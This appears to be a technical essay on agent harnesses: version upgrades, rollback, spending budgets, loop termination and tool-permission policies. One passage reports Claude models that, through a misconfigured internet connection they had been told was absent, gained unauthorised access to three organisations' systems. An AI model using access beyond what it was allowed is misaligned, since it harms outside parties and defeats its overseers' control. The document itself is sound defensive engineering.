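Finished calls are harder to translate. An old `read_file` call gives its position in bytes, while the new `view_file` call uses line numbers. An exact translation therefore requires the file as it was when the agent read it, and the agent may have edited it since. It is usually better to leave finished calls alone and add a message that explains the new tool names. Rewriting the history would also cause cache misses, and Anthropic's API might reject the result.

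An upgrade normally restarts the harness, which is risky even if every format stays the same. If the old process ran a command and stopped before it recorded the result, the new one can't tell from the log whether the command ran. Repeating a test run is harmless, but repeating other commands could send a second payment or email. The harness can stop accepting new steps before an upgrade and wait for the current one to finish. For actions with lasting effects, it can also attach an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat.

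### Automatic updates and pinning

Pinning means installing one exact version and keeping it until somebody decides to change it, while an automatic updater installs each release as it arrives. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that users who suspect a regression occasionally recommend pinning an older version, though most blame the model.

Neither policy is safer in general. Pinning the last Codex release before the environment-variable fault that Fitch described would have avoided the fault, but pinning the next release would have kept it even after the fix. Pinning also delays security fixes, and a pinned version quickly falls behind when a project releases every few days. For a team with some test tasks, a reasonable compromise is to pin the version, try each new release on those tasks, and install it after a few days if nothing goes wrong, or sooner if it contains a security fix.

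Strict library pins can also cause conflicts between frameworks. According to Wang and colleagues, CrewAI pins LiteLLM and Pydantic so tightly that it often can't share an installation with other frameworks.

The greater weakness of pinning is that it works only for components the user has a copy of, and users have no copy of a hosted model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and later announced that it would remove the model from Codex on 14 October for people who sign in with a ChatGPT plan. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers who use the API could keep using it. Whether a pinned model remained available therefore depended on how the user signed in, so the example manifest includes the sign-in method.

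Replacing GPT-5.5 meant finding every place where its name appeared. Elbalad News' *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026) mentions workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts. A forgotten scheduled task is the most likely to fail unnoticed.

OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as a replacement for GPT-5.5, with GPT-6 Astra as another option. But Vaughan points out that GPT-5.6 requires version 0.144.0 or later of the Codex command-line harness. A plan subscriber who had pinned both GPT-5.5 and an older harness would have lost the model on 14 October and would have had to upgrade the harness to switch to GPT-5.6. In *Codex desktop*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of the desktop app reported a similar error, "unknown model gpt-5.6-sol", while GPT-5.5 still worked. An outdated app would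 explain the error, but another user blamed a messy launch, and the thread doesn't establish the cause.

The accounts of the October retirement are announcements made beforehand, so they show what OpenAI planned, not how many agents stopped working. OpenAI seems to have followed its plan for the API, since TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) still listed no API shutdown date for GPT-5.5 on 1 December. Users who moved to GPT-5.6 in Codex soon faced another move. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 would leave Codex on 23 December, 70 days after GPT-5.5, because OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old.

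API users get more warning. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. But it lists GPT-4.1 with only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The API also offers an optional `shutdown_date` for each model, which a harness can check at startup.

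Providers handle retired models differently. After OpenAI shuts down a model in the API, requests for it fail. Google Cloud's *model versions* also describes an error as the typical response, whereas the Gemini API has redirected several retired names to newer models. An error stops the agent and makes the problem obvious, while a redirect keeps it running but may cause a behavioural regression that nobody notices. A cautious developer would prefer the error for an agent that edits code or spends money. A harness can raise one itself if the model named in the reply isn't the one it requested.

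Even a planned model replacement requires changing more than the model's name. GPT-5 accepted `minimal` as a reasoning effort, but TecAdmin notes that this setting isn't listed for GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, also costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token, so keeping a budget of 50 cents would cut off some runs that used to finish.

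Upgrading a harness can also break its compatibility with a model provider. OpenAI plans to remove Codex's support for Chat Completions, an older API format that some other providers use. Users whose provider supports only that format will have to stay on an old version of Codex or change providers.

### Why going back can fail

Rollback means reinstalling the previous version after a bad release, which works well for a harness that stores nothing. But suppose version 2 has been in use for a day before its developers notice that it doubles the cost of each task. By then it has started new runs and converted old ones, and their saved states contain `spent_usd` and calls to `write_to_file`. Version 1 can't read these states because it predates the new format and has no code to convert them back.

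The worst result is that version 1 loads the state anyway. If it ignores `spent_usd` and starts `spent` at zero, the rollback removes the cost problem from new runs but resets the budget of every run in progress. A harness should check the schema number first and refuse any state it doesn't recognise.

Developers can make rollback possible by spreading a change of format over two releases:

| Release | Formats it can read | Format it writes | Can the team return to the release before? |
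|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Old | Old | Not relevant here |
| 1.5 | Old and new | Old | Yes, because 1.4 can read everything that 1.5 writes |
| 2.0 | Old and new | New | Yes, because 1.5 can read the new format |

A user who updates straight from 1.4 to 2.0, as infrequent updaters are most likely to do, gets no such protection and needs a backup of the old state. Restoring that backup discards whatever the agent did after the update. If 2.0 is expensive but not dangerous, the team could also let runs already started on 2.0 finish there and start all others on 1.5.

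Version 1.5 must be able to read a saved run's format and have the tools that the run is about to use, so it should accept `write_to_file` before version 2.0 starts requesting it.

Reinstalling an earlier version of a package also leaves much of the manifest unchanged. Remote settings, feature flags and the model behind an alias stay as they are unless somebody restores them separately. An automatic updater that is still on may reinstall version 2.0 the same night.

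## How can budgets and stop conditions be stated and tested as invariants?

A new release may change how well an agent works, but it should never let a run spend more than the user allowed or continue forever. Developers can state both requirements as invariants and test them exactly. The loop shown earlier meets only a weak version of the spending requirement, because a run can exceed its budget by the cost of one reply.

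In *Agent Contracts*, a framework for limiting agents' resource use, Ye and Tan (2026) trace this weakness to the fact that a call's token use is unknown until the call ends. A check on tokens already used can block the next call but not the one that goes over the limit. A harness can do better if it knows the maximum number of tokens a call could use.

### Reserving the cost of a call

Let *B* be the budget, *spent* the cost of all finished calls, and *reserved* the worst-case cost of all calls in progress or about to start. The budget invariant is

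spent + reserved ≤ *B*.

The harness checks this invariant before each model call and includes the new call's worst-case cost in *reserved*. That cost is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the reply's token limit times the output price. With invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 tokens of context and a reply limit of 8,000 tokens costs at most $0.04 + $0.08 = $0.12.

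Suppose that *B* is $1.00, the run has spent $0.93, and a call can cost $0.12. A harness that checks only whether *spent* is below *B* makes the call, and the run can end at $1.05. The total can be higher if the main agent has started four subagents, which are helper agents with loops of their own. All four may check the budget before any of their calls is charged. Each check passes because *spent* is still $0.93, and the total can reach 0.93 + 4 × 0.12 = $1.41.

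Adding the worst-case cost to the check would block all four calls here, but it doesn't solve the problem of simultaneous checks. With $0.85 spent, there is room for one more call. Four subagents that check at the same moment would each conclude that their own call fits, and the total could reach $1.33. The harness therefore has to check and reserve in one atomic step, so that no other agent can use the account in between:

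```python
def reserve(account, worst_case):
    with account.lock:            # one agent at a time
        if account.spent + account.reserved + worst_case > account.budget:
            return False
        account.reserved += worst_case
        return True

def settle(account, worst_case, actual):
    with account.lock:
        account.reserved -= worst_case
        account.spent += actual
```

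Now the first subagent raises `reserved` to $0.12. For the second, the sum is 0.85 + 0.12 + 0.12 = $1.09, so `reserve` rejects the call, and it rejects the other two for the same reason. If the first call costs only $0.03, `settle` replaces the reservation with that amount. The run has then spent $0.88, and another $0.12 reservation would bring the total to exactly $1.00.

Only `reserve` and `settle` change the account. `reserve` rejects any change that would break the budget invariant, and `settle` can't increase the sum as long as the actual cost is no higher than the worst case. So if the invariant holds at the start, it holds throughout the run.

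The weak point is the worst-case estimate, which requires correct prices, an upper bound on input tokens, and a provider that enforces the reply limit, including for reasoning tokens. Dividing the number of characters by four, a common shortcut, can undercount the input tokens.

A strict budget also leaves money unused. At $0.93, the run stops with seven cents left even though the next call might have cost only three. The harness could lower the reply limit to 3,000 tokens, which reduces the call's maximum cost to seven cents. But a low limit can cut a reply off, and in Liu and Han's OpenCode runs with Qwen3.8-27B, nearly every run that ended with a cut-off reply failed.

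To test the atomic step, a developer can make every call cost its maximum, hold four scripted subagents at the budget check, and release them together. With $0.85 already spent, the harness should allow only one call. A test that runs the subagents one after another would pass even with the faulty code.

### Contracts between agents

Ye and Tan's contracts combine soft enforcement, which tells the agent in its prompt how much of its budget is left, with hard enforcement, which halts the agent. Only hard enforcement can support an invariant, because a model may not follow its prompt. The contracts enforce cost ceilings by adding up past costs and limiting the length of each reply, and Ye and Tan describe these ceilings as approximate.

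*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages processes. It distinguishes a preliminary check, which sets aside none of the budget, from a reservation, which records the maximum use before a call starts. It also counts each use against the budgets of the agent responsible and every agent above it, so a subagent can't bypass its parent's budget.

If a connection drops after the harness sends a request, the provider may still charge for it. *Agent libOS* therefore releases the budget reserved for a call only if the call certainly never started. Otherwise, it counts the full reserved amount as spent unless it has a better measurement. This may overstate the cost, but recording nothing could let spending exceed the budget.

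*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded a budget, and proposes using Rust's type system to prevent some of the underlying bugs. The compiler rejects a program that copies a budget, spends it twice or keeps using it after handing it to another agent. But it can't determine what a call will cost, so the program still has to estimate that.

In a comparison of *Token Budgets* with *Agent Contracts*, both refused all 30 test requests before making any API call. This shows that their preliminary checks work, but since neither made a call, the test didn't measure how well they handle actual costs.

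### Costs that escape the count

A correct `reserve` function protects only the calls that go through it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions, each with an invariant and a test, and applies them to Joshi's own private harness. Joshi judged that it met 11 of the 30 requirements and failed 14; the other 5 were untested. The results provide concrete examples of faults, but a single harness can't show how common they are.

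Retries are one way for calls to go uncounted against a budget. When Joshi simulated an overloaded provider, the harness sent 18 requests, because one part of the code started six rounds and another part tried three times in each. The display never showed more than the second attempt of a round. If the harness reserved 12 cents, the maximum charge for one attempt, to cover the whole series, and the provider charged that maximum every time, the bill would be $2.16. Providers might not charge for a request they reject as overloaded, but they may well charge for a reply that breaks off halfway, so each attempt needs its own reservation.

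Compaction also requires a model call, and it happens when the history is at its longest. At the invented prices, reading 150,000 tokens costs 30 cents, excluding the cost of writing the summary. In Joshi's harness, no task's cost included the background calls for checking commands and managing memory.

Cached tokens cause errors because libraries count them differently. Anthropic's API excludes them from its input token count, while the OpenAI and LangChain libraries that Arjmandi used include them. A harness that treats Anthropic's figure as the total will miss most of the input. Arjmandi made the opposite mistake in his study, adding the cached tokens to a figure that already included them. For a call with 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 were read from the cache and 50 were written to it, the ledger showed 1,950.

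The first published version of the study contained this error and stated that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. Arjmandi withdrew both figures and replaced them with the lower estimates given earlier. When reserving budget, it is safest to assume that nothing will come from the cache and that the provider will charge its higher price for writing to it.

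If each subagent receives a fresh budget, the main agent's budget doesn't limit total spending. A main agent and four subagents with a dollar each can spend five dollars. Resuming a session can have the same effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, the budget in its Agent SDK counts only what the current call to the SDK spends. A resumed session's earlier costs don't count, and the `/clear` command starts the budget again. A user who resumes a session four times with a one-dollar budget could therefore spend about five dollars. Anyone writing a budget invariant has to specify whether it covers a call, a session or a whole task.

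Some limits never take effect because the framework ignores the setting, as in the configuration bugs described earlier. A test can catch this by setting a very low limit and checking that the run stops. A harness also needs a rule for models it has no price for. Joshi's harness refuses to start a run with a spending cap in that case, which is safer than treating the price as zero.

The best general test compares the harness's total with an independent record. During testing, a scripted provider can log every request it receives, including failed ones, and the two totals must match. In live use, the independent record is the provider's bill. Arjmandi's corrected estimates came within 2–4% of what OpenAI charged, but fell 27–29% short of what Anthropic charged. The 58 runs without a usage record probably explain most of the shortfall.

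### A spending limit that failed both ways

Arjmandi also gives a first-hand account of a study-wide spending limit that failed repeatedly in one week of August 2026. In the first rehearsal, the database returned numbers in a format that the ledger code couldn't write, so every attempt to record a cost failed. The limit had no data to act on, and 72 paid sessions ran without it. Arjmandi changed the program to halt whenever it can't record a cost.

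The second rehearsal had a limit of €100 and a recorded cost of €275. That figure came from the same faulty ledger, so the real overshoot was probably smaller. Arjmandi then made the program estimate the cost of all runs in progress before starting another, which is close to a reservation.

In the main experiment, the limit stopped the program too early, after 502 runs, when its ledger showed €3,303. The ledger had recorded about $3,200 for the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, but their balances had fallen by only about $870. Arjmandi raised the limit and finished the experiment two days later.

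At the early halt, the solve rates for the four main combinations of harness and model were about 5 points higher than the final ones, possibly because the slowest runs hadn't finished. A wrong cost figure can therefore distort comparisons of success rates as well as costs.

### Showing that the loop ends

A loop can make at most *N* passes if it has a counter that starts at a whole number *N*, every path round the loop lowers the counter by at least one, and the loop stops at zero. If each pass contains at most *k* calls or waits, and each of these ends within *T* seconds, the run ends within *N* × *k* × *T* seconds, plus the harness's own computing time.

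A run with 40 turns, six calls per turn and a timeout of 150 seconds per call could take up to 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. Few users would want to wait that long, so a harness should also have a deadline for the whole run. It can then limit each call to its normal timeout or the time left in the run, whichever is shorter.

The harness needs both the counter and the timeouts, because a single command can hang forever without a timeout, and the agent can keep making quick calls indefinitely without a counter. A money budget can replace the counter only if every pass costs at least some positive minimum. If the agent runs on a local model priced at zero, it never uses up the budget.

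The usual mistake is a path that skips the counter:

```python
while turns < max_turns:
    reply = model(build_context(SYSTEM_PROMPT, tools, trace))
    if reply.is_empty:
        continue                  # tries again without counting
    turns += 1
    ...
```

If the model keeps sending empty replies, this loop never ends. Moving `turns += 1` above the model call fixes this. A test can use a scripted model that always returns an empty reply and check that the harness makes exactly `max_turns` requests.

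Large harnesses have many such paths. The main function of Joshi's harness has 62 places where the code leaves the loop or starts another pass, 21 of them `continue` statements. Recordings of 65 scenarios reached only 16 of these places. The full set of tests reached all 62, mostly through scripted faults such as dropped connections and malformed replies. A developer who tests only normal runs will miss most of the places where a counter could go wrong.

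Hooks, code that users attach to events in the harness, can also restart the loop. Suppose a hook runs the tests whenever the model signals that it has finished, and restarts the loop if they fail. If the tests need a database that isn't installed, the agent may loop forever. A turn limit doesn't help if each restart calls `run` again with a new counter, so the harness has to keep one counter for the whole task.

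A turn limit on each agent doesn't limit the total number of turns if agents can start subagents. Suppose each agent has a limit of ten turns and starts one subagent on every turn. With three levels of agents, the total can reach 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 turns, although no agent exceeds its own limit. A single turn counter shared by all the agents prevents this.

A timeout must also stop the command itself, not just the harness's wait for it. In Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second timeout kept running in the background after the harness had reported the timeout. The command ran to completion, and the run didn't end until 45 seconds had passed. To test for this, a developer can run a command that would create a file after its timeout, wait past that point, and check that the file doesn't exist. A test that checked only the error message would pass even if the command were still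 running.

### Recording why a run ended

The harness should record one reason for each ending, because different endings call for different responses.

| Stop reason | What must have happened | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The model sent a complete final reply and any required checks passed | Review the result |
| Turn limit | The counter reached zero with work still to do | Inspect the work, then perhaps allow more turns |
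| Time limit | The deadline passed | Look for a slow or stuck call |
| Budget | The next call could have exceeded the budget | Decide whether to spend more |
| Lack of progress | The agent repeated itself a set number of times | Change the task or the instructions |
| Cancellation | A person or another program stopped the run | Check for unfinished changes |
| Error | A failure remained after all permitted retries | Fix the cause |

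The invariant is that every run has exactly one stop reason, and that the harness never reports a limit, a cancellation or an error as completion. The loop shown earlier violates this if the connection drops just before a tool call arrives, because the harness receives only the text "I'll run the tests now" and records `"finished"`.

Joshi's harness had this fault. When a reply ended without the provider's end marker, the harness stored it as complete and exited with code 0, the code for success. It also exited with code 0 after a user cancelled a command. A harness should require the provider's end marker before it accepts a reply as final.

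After a cancellation, a program can also assign a result to the wrong task. Anthropic warns that after a program calls `interrupt()`, the old task's messages, including its final result, stay in the queue. A program that immediately sends a new request and reads one response will get the old task's response. A test can cancel one task, start another with a different expected answer, and check which answer comes back.

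Lack of progress is the hardest stop condition to define. An agent that sends the same request five times may be stuck, or it may be waiting for a server to start. A fixed rule will sometimes stop useful work, but the harness can at least apply it consistently and record that it did.

Ordinary use may rarely trigger such rules. In about three weeks of one person's use, Joshi's logs recorded 320 completions, 40 stops by the user, three stops at the turn limit and one by the rule against repetition. The counts are incomplete, but in this case the user stopped the agent far more often than the harness did.

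Test tasks produce many more wasted runs when they contain deliberate obstacles. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that faced obstacles such as persistent barriers and limits on verification. Giving the agents an additional tool reduced the number of runs that ended at the step limit from 1,454 to 285. The researchers caution that fewer steps are not always better, because further work can still be useful when an agent can't fully check its result.

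### The limits in three agent SDKs

Many developers rely on the limits that their SDK provides, and these differ in what they count.

| SDK | What the limit counts | When it takes effect | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns, or the estimated cost of the current call to the SDK | When the run reaches the turn limit or its recorded cost reaches the budget | A result marked `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd` |
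| OpenAI Agents SDK | Passes round the loop | When the run would exceed `max_turns` | A `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception |
| LangGraph | Steps of the workflow graph | When the graph reaches `recursion_limit` without finishing | A `GraphRecursionError` exception |

All three distinguish hitting a limit from success, but a program can still misread the result. In the Claude Agent SDK, the result includes a `stop_reason`, which Anthropic defines as why the model stopped generating its last message before the run hit the limit. A program that reads this field instead of the result's type may miss that the run was incomplete. The SDK also sets no limit by default, in which case, according to Anthropic, the loop runs until Claude finishes.

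OpenAI describes a loop that starts another pass after tool calls and after a handoff, in which one agent gives the task to another. Handoffs therefore use up turns even if no tool runs. The word "turn" can be confusing because OpenAI's *Running agents* calls an entire run one "application-level turn", while setting `max_turns` to ten limits the passes within that run.

An exception is hard to mistake for success, but it can make finished work difficult to recover. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing access to the last tool result when the exception occurred. The user caught the exception and tried another pass, but that raised it again. OpenAI's JavaScript version has an error handler that receives the history so far, which would help here. Developers should test that their program can still recover partial work after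 reaching a limit.

LangGraph's limit doesn't directly bound the number of model calls. Agents that run in parallel share a step, so four of them could make 40 calls in ten steps. None of the three turn or step limits bounds the cost either, since a single turn can include a very long context.

A developer who moves an agent between these SDKs therefore can't simply copy the limit. The developer should run the same task under a low limit in both and count the model calls.

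### Runs that succeed after the limit

In Arjmandi's study, the program cancelled any run that reached 1,200 seconds and then tested whatever patch the agent had produced. Of the 81 graded runs that reached this limit, 22 passed. Under the study's original plan, every timeout would have counted as a failure.

The rule for scoring timeouts determines which harness comes out ahead in this comparison, because deepagents was slower. With Claude Opus 4.8, it reached the time limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. Eleven of those 32 runs had a correct patch. If Arjmandi had counted them as failures, the solve rate for deepagents would have dropped from 50% to 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by almost 6 points instead of trailing by about 1. Neither difference would be convincing with 80 tasks.

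A harness should therefore record the stop reason separately from the test result. If a run is recorded as "time limit, tests passed", the user may want to keep the patch. Developers can also see that the agent failed to stop when it was done, though Arjmandi's data don't show how long each correct patch had existed.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines when coding agents should stop and reports a cost saving of 22.8%. Its results also depend on what counts as the agent's patch. When the researchers gave priority to the patch the agent had formally submitted, the original agent's resolve rate fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points, depending on the set of tasks. Many submitted patches couldn't be applied to the code. Anyone testing an earlier stopping point needs to settle this definition first, or a change in scoring may look like an effect of stopping.

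### Do harnesses fail in characteristic ways?

Vats and Golev sorted their 300 runs by how each one ended. Every run had a limit of 900 seconds. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a limit of 40 turns, but the test platform offered no such setting for OpenCode. The table combines the runs with both models, giving 100 per harness.

| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 47 | 46 |
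| Stopped without declaring success | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Declared success, but the tests failed | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Time limit | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Turn limit | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Harness failed to start or exited with an error | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Infrastructure error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

They conclude that each harness has its own pattern of failure whichever model it runs. Goose stops when it is stuck, OpenHands-SDK declares success too readily or runs out of turns, and OpenCode runs out of time. The patterns are broadly similar for the two models. The clear exception is Goose, which reached the turn limit once with Qwen 3.6 Plus and eight times with MiniMax M2.5.

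Some of the differences probably come from how the researchers classified the runs. OpenCode has no turn-limit failures because it had no turn limit. A run counts as declaring success only if the agent called a finishing function. Goose and OpenCode may instead end with a text message, as the loop shown earlier does. If so, their false claims of success would be counted in the row above. This is likely, since two hundred runs produced no recorded false claims. Vats and Golev's advice that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success therefore doesn't follow from these data.

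The classification also checks for exceptions before it checks whether the agent solved the task. The table contains 133 solved runs, but the published pass rates imply 139. The other six may well have produced a correct result before hitting the time limit or crashing, like the 22 runs in Arjmandi's study.

Results from other research are mixed. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of runs with the Terminus 2 harness, but in 12–13% with Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. The tasks were not identical, because the system generated new ones as it searched for failures. *From Evidence to Action* found that changing the harness often changed the type of failure. With DeepSeek's model, Inspect led to more failures after the agent had gathered its evidence, but the agent acted too early about as often.

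*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) analyzed 1,508 failed runs on Android tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. With the model fixed, the share of each failure type differed by only a few percentage points across three harnesses. Changing the model made a much larger difference, and GPT-5.3 Codex ended runs prematurely far more often than the Claude models.

These results may depend on the categories. Vats and Golev's categories mostly describe how a run ended, which the harness's limits partly determine. When a developer compares two releases, a shift from "completion" to "time limit" is a useful warning only if both releases used the same limits and the same rules for classifying how a run ended.

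## How can a release be checked against the list of allowed tools?

A run can stay within its budget, end for the right reason and still do damage if the agent uses a tool it shouldn't have. To prevent this, a harness needs a permission policy, a set of rules about which agents may use which tools and with what arguments. Whenever the harness executes a call, the policy in force at that moment must allow it. With *g* for the agent, *t* for the tool, *a* for the arguments and *P* for the policy, the invariant is

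*P*(*g*, *t*, *a*) = allow, for every executed call.

A plain list of tool names, like the one in the earlier loop, covers only *t*. It can't allow `npm test` while blocking `npm publish`, because both are `Bash` calls, and it can't give a reviewing subagent fewer tools than the main agent.

*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that developers can embed in other programs. Besides allowing or denying a tool call, the harness can ask the user, who must approve that exact call before it runs. If the call waits overnight for approval and an administrator tightens the policy in the meantime, the harness must check the policy again before executing the call.

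### Hiding a tool and refusing to run it

A harness can hide a tool by leaving its definition out of the context, or it can refuse the model's calls to that tool. According to Qoder's command-line documentation, the `tools.exclude` setting removes tools from discovery at startup, while separate permission rules allow a call, deny it or ask the user.

Hiding a tool changes only what the model receives. The model may still request it, for example because the name appears in the history of a resumed run. This loop hides tools but never refuses one:

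```python
visible = {name: tool for name, tool in tools.items() if name not in hidden}
reply = model(build_context(SYSTEM_PROMPT, visible, trace))
for call in reply.tool_calls:
    result = tools[call.name](call.args)     # the full table, not `visible`
```

Hiding disallowed tools from the model saves tokens and keeps it from wasting turns on calls that the harness would refuse. However, the harness must still refuse those calls, because only the refusal ensures that disallowed tools never run.

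An instruction in the prompt is weaker still, since the model may ignore it. A prompt can also include a restriction that isn't actually in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew the connection was open, and Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped prevent the incidents.

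### How ordinary changes break the rule

When an agent gains more power than its users expect, it is usually because a change made for another reason altered what the existing rules match.

Renaming a tool is the simplest case. Suppose a policy forbids `write_file` and allows everything else. If a release renames the tool to `write_to_file`, as Google did in its Antigravity agent, the rule no longer matches and the agent can write files. If the policy instead allows only the tools it lists, the same change blocks the tool and breaks the agent, which is annoying but much safer.

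A release can also change a tool's arguments. Roo Code (2025) removed the `line_count` argument from its `write_to_file` tool in a small release, 3.35.4. If a user had a rule that used `line_count` to require approval for files of more than 500 lines, the harness might then have required approval for every file or for none, depending on how it treats a missing value.

A release may also turn on a new tool by default. According to QwenLM's *Release v0.23.2*, the notes for a Qwen Code release, the developers turned on built-in web search for users on some plans. The notes list no known breaking changes, which is defensible because existing programs keep working, but an agent that couldn't search the web before may now be able to.

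A wildcard can allow new tools without anyone editing it. If a policy allows `issue_*` so that the agent can read and comment on bug reports, it will also allow `issue_delete` as soon as the issue tracker offers such a tool. The agent's access also depends on how the harness combines several lists. QwenLM's *Release v0.12.1* added an option to join lists of allowed and excluded MCP servers from different settings files. If one list had previously replaced the other, joining two lists of allowed servers would widen the agent's access, while joining two lists of excluded servers would narrow it.

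Subagents often need far fewer tools than the main agent. Under the security principle of least privilege, each component should have only the permissions its job requires, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to every tool, needed or not. Even if a harness has a separate policy for subagents, a developer who reorganises the code that starts them might forget to pass it on, and a subagent may then get the main agent's permissions. A rule that a subagent can never do more than the main agent wouldn't catch this, because the two would have equal permissions.

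An external server can redefine its tools during a run, so a rule may allow something different under the same name. The toolregistry-hub changelog describes a tool server that watches its configuration file and adds, replaces or removes tools without restarting. If the server can't be pinned, the harness can store a hash of each approved definition and refuse calls to a tool whose definition has changed. This doesn't help if the server changes what a tool does without changing its definition.

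New ways to call existing tools can accidentally bypass a check. Version 0.14.0 of ToolRegistry, a library for managing an agent's tools, lets a model write a Python program that calls several tools. According to ToolRegistry's changelog, these calls go through the same function as ordinary ones, which applies the permissions and logs each call. If the program had called the tools directly, the existing permissions would have applied only to ordinary calls.

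### When permitted tools disappear

The opposite fault leaves an agent without tools it should have. Ben Sghaier and colleagues left version 0.0.11 of Qwen Code out of their experiment because a known bug severely restricted the available tools, which would have made its results unrepresentative. They don't say what caused the bug. In *(URGENT) Cursor CLI not including MCPs in CI mode in first prompt*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that MCP tools were missing when the coding agent ran in its mode for automated builds.

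A fault can also affect only one mode of running the harness. QwenLM's *Release v0.7.1-preview.0* lists a fix that makes the check for excluded tools account for the `--acp` option. Users can't tell from the one-line entry whether the fault had made tools available or removed them.

Benchmarks may fail to reveal that a tool has been lost if the model can use the shell instead, as Claude Opus 5 did in Liu and Han's experiment. A policy that allows only a few shell commands would have blocked this workaround.

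### Comparing permissions before an upgrade

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has this policy under version 1.4 of an invented harness:

```yaml
default: deny
main:
  - Read(project/**)
  - Edit(project/src/**)
  - Bash(npm test)
  - issue_*
reviewer:
  - Read(project/**)
```

Version 1.5 renames `Edit` to `edit_file` and introduces `web_search`, which comes with its own default of "allow". Because of a bug, it also starts the reviewer with the main agent's permissions. Around the same time, the issue tracker adds `issue_delete`. Nobody has edited the policy file, so comparing the old file with the new one shows no change. The effective permissions, meaning the calls that the harness would really allow, are quite different:

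| Call | Main, 1.4 | Main, 1.5 | Reviewer, 1.4 | Reviewer, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit a file in `src/` | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run `npm test` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `issue_read` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `issue_delete` | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| `web_search` | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The upgrade adds six permissions and removes one, so the total goes from five to ten. `web_search` is allowed despite `default: deny` because this harness checks a tool's own default before the general one. Real policies can have several such layers. *Agentao* combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for a single run, the user's rules, presets for each mode, and defaults for individual tools.

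A program can compute the difference by asking both versions about the same calls:

```python
def allowed_calls(release):
    return {(agent, tool, args)
            for agent in release.agents
            for tool in release.tools           # including hidden tools
            for args in SAMPLES[tool]
            if release.decide(agent, tool, args) == "allow"}

added   = allowed_calls(new) - allowed_calls(old)
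removed = allowed_calls(old) - allowed_calls(new)
```

`SAMPLES` contains example arguments for each tool, such as a file in `src/`, one elsewhere in the project and one outside it. A new tool has no examples, so the program stops with an error until somebody adds them, which reminds them to think about the tool. A call that used to require the user's approval and now runs without it appears in `added`.

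Testing with sample calls can miss a change that affects only calls outside the sample. If the rules use only exact names and simple patterns, a program can compare two versions completely, but if a rule can contain arbitrary code, no general method can determine whether two versions of it agree on every call.

The team should block the release until a named person has approved each addition. In this example, that person might allow `web_search` for the main agent, deny it to the reviewer, and replace `issue_*` with `issue_read`. The reviewer's other new permissions come from the bug, which needs to be fixed, and the editing rule needs to be updated with the tool's new name. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that analyses a policy before deployment and loads the same policy at run time, so the policy in use can't differ from the one analysed.

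The developers should also run one positive and one negative test for each rule. A scripted model requests a call that should run and another that the harness should refuse:

| Rule | Should run | Should not run | Result on 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reads the project | Read `src/auth.ts` | Read a file outside the project | Both pass |
| Main edits `src/` | Edit `src/auth.ts` | Edit `package.json` | The positive test fails |
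| Main runs the tests | `npm test` | `npm publish` | Both pass |
| Main uses `issue_*` | `issue_read` | `project_read`, another tracker tool | Both pass |
| Reviewer reads the project | Read `src/auth.ts` | `npm test` | The negative test fails |

The tools should be harmless stand-ins that record whether they ran, since a failed negative test means the harness executed the forbidden call.

These ten tests catch the renamed tool and the reviewer's extra permissions, but not `issue_delete` or `web_search`, which didn't exist when the developers wrote the tests. The comparison catches all four, but it only checks what `decide` returns, so it would miss a release in which some part of the harness never calls `decide`. The tests run the actual harness, so they can catch that if the developers run them in every mode and through every route to a tool.

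### If the policy fails to load

A policy file may be missing, damaged or written for another version. This code handles the problem badly:

```python
try:
    policy = parse(read(policy_file))
except (FileNotFoundError, ParseError):
    policy = []          # no rules
```

If the harness treats an empty list as "nothing forbidden", a typing mistake that empties the list removes every restriction. The safe response is to deny by default, executing no calls until the harness has a valid policy. The harness should also report why it is blocking calls, or the user will see only that the agent's tools have stopped working.

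The same applies to a single rule that the harness can't interpret. Skipping an unknown "allow" rule is harmless, but skipping an unknown "deny" rule may permit the call it was meant to stop, so it is safer to reject the whole file. If a rule crashes while checking a call, the harness should refuse the call.

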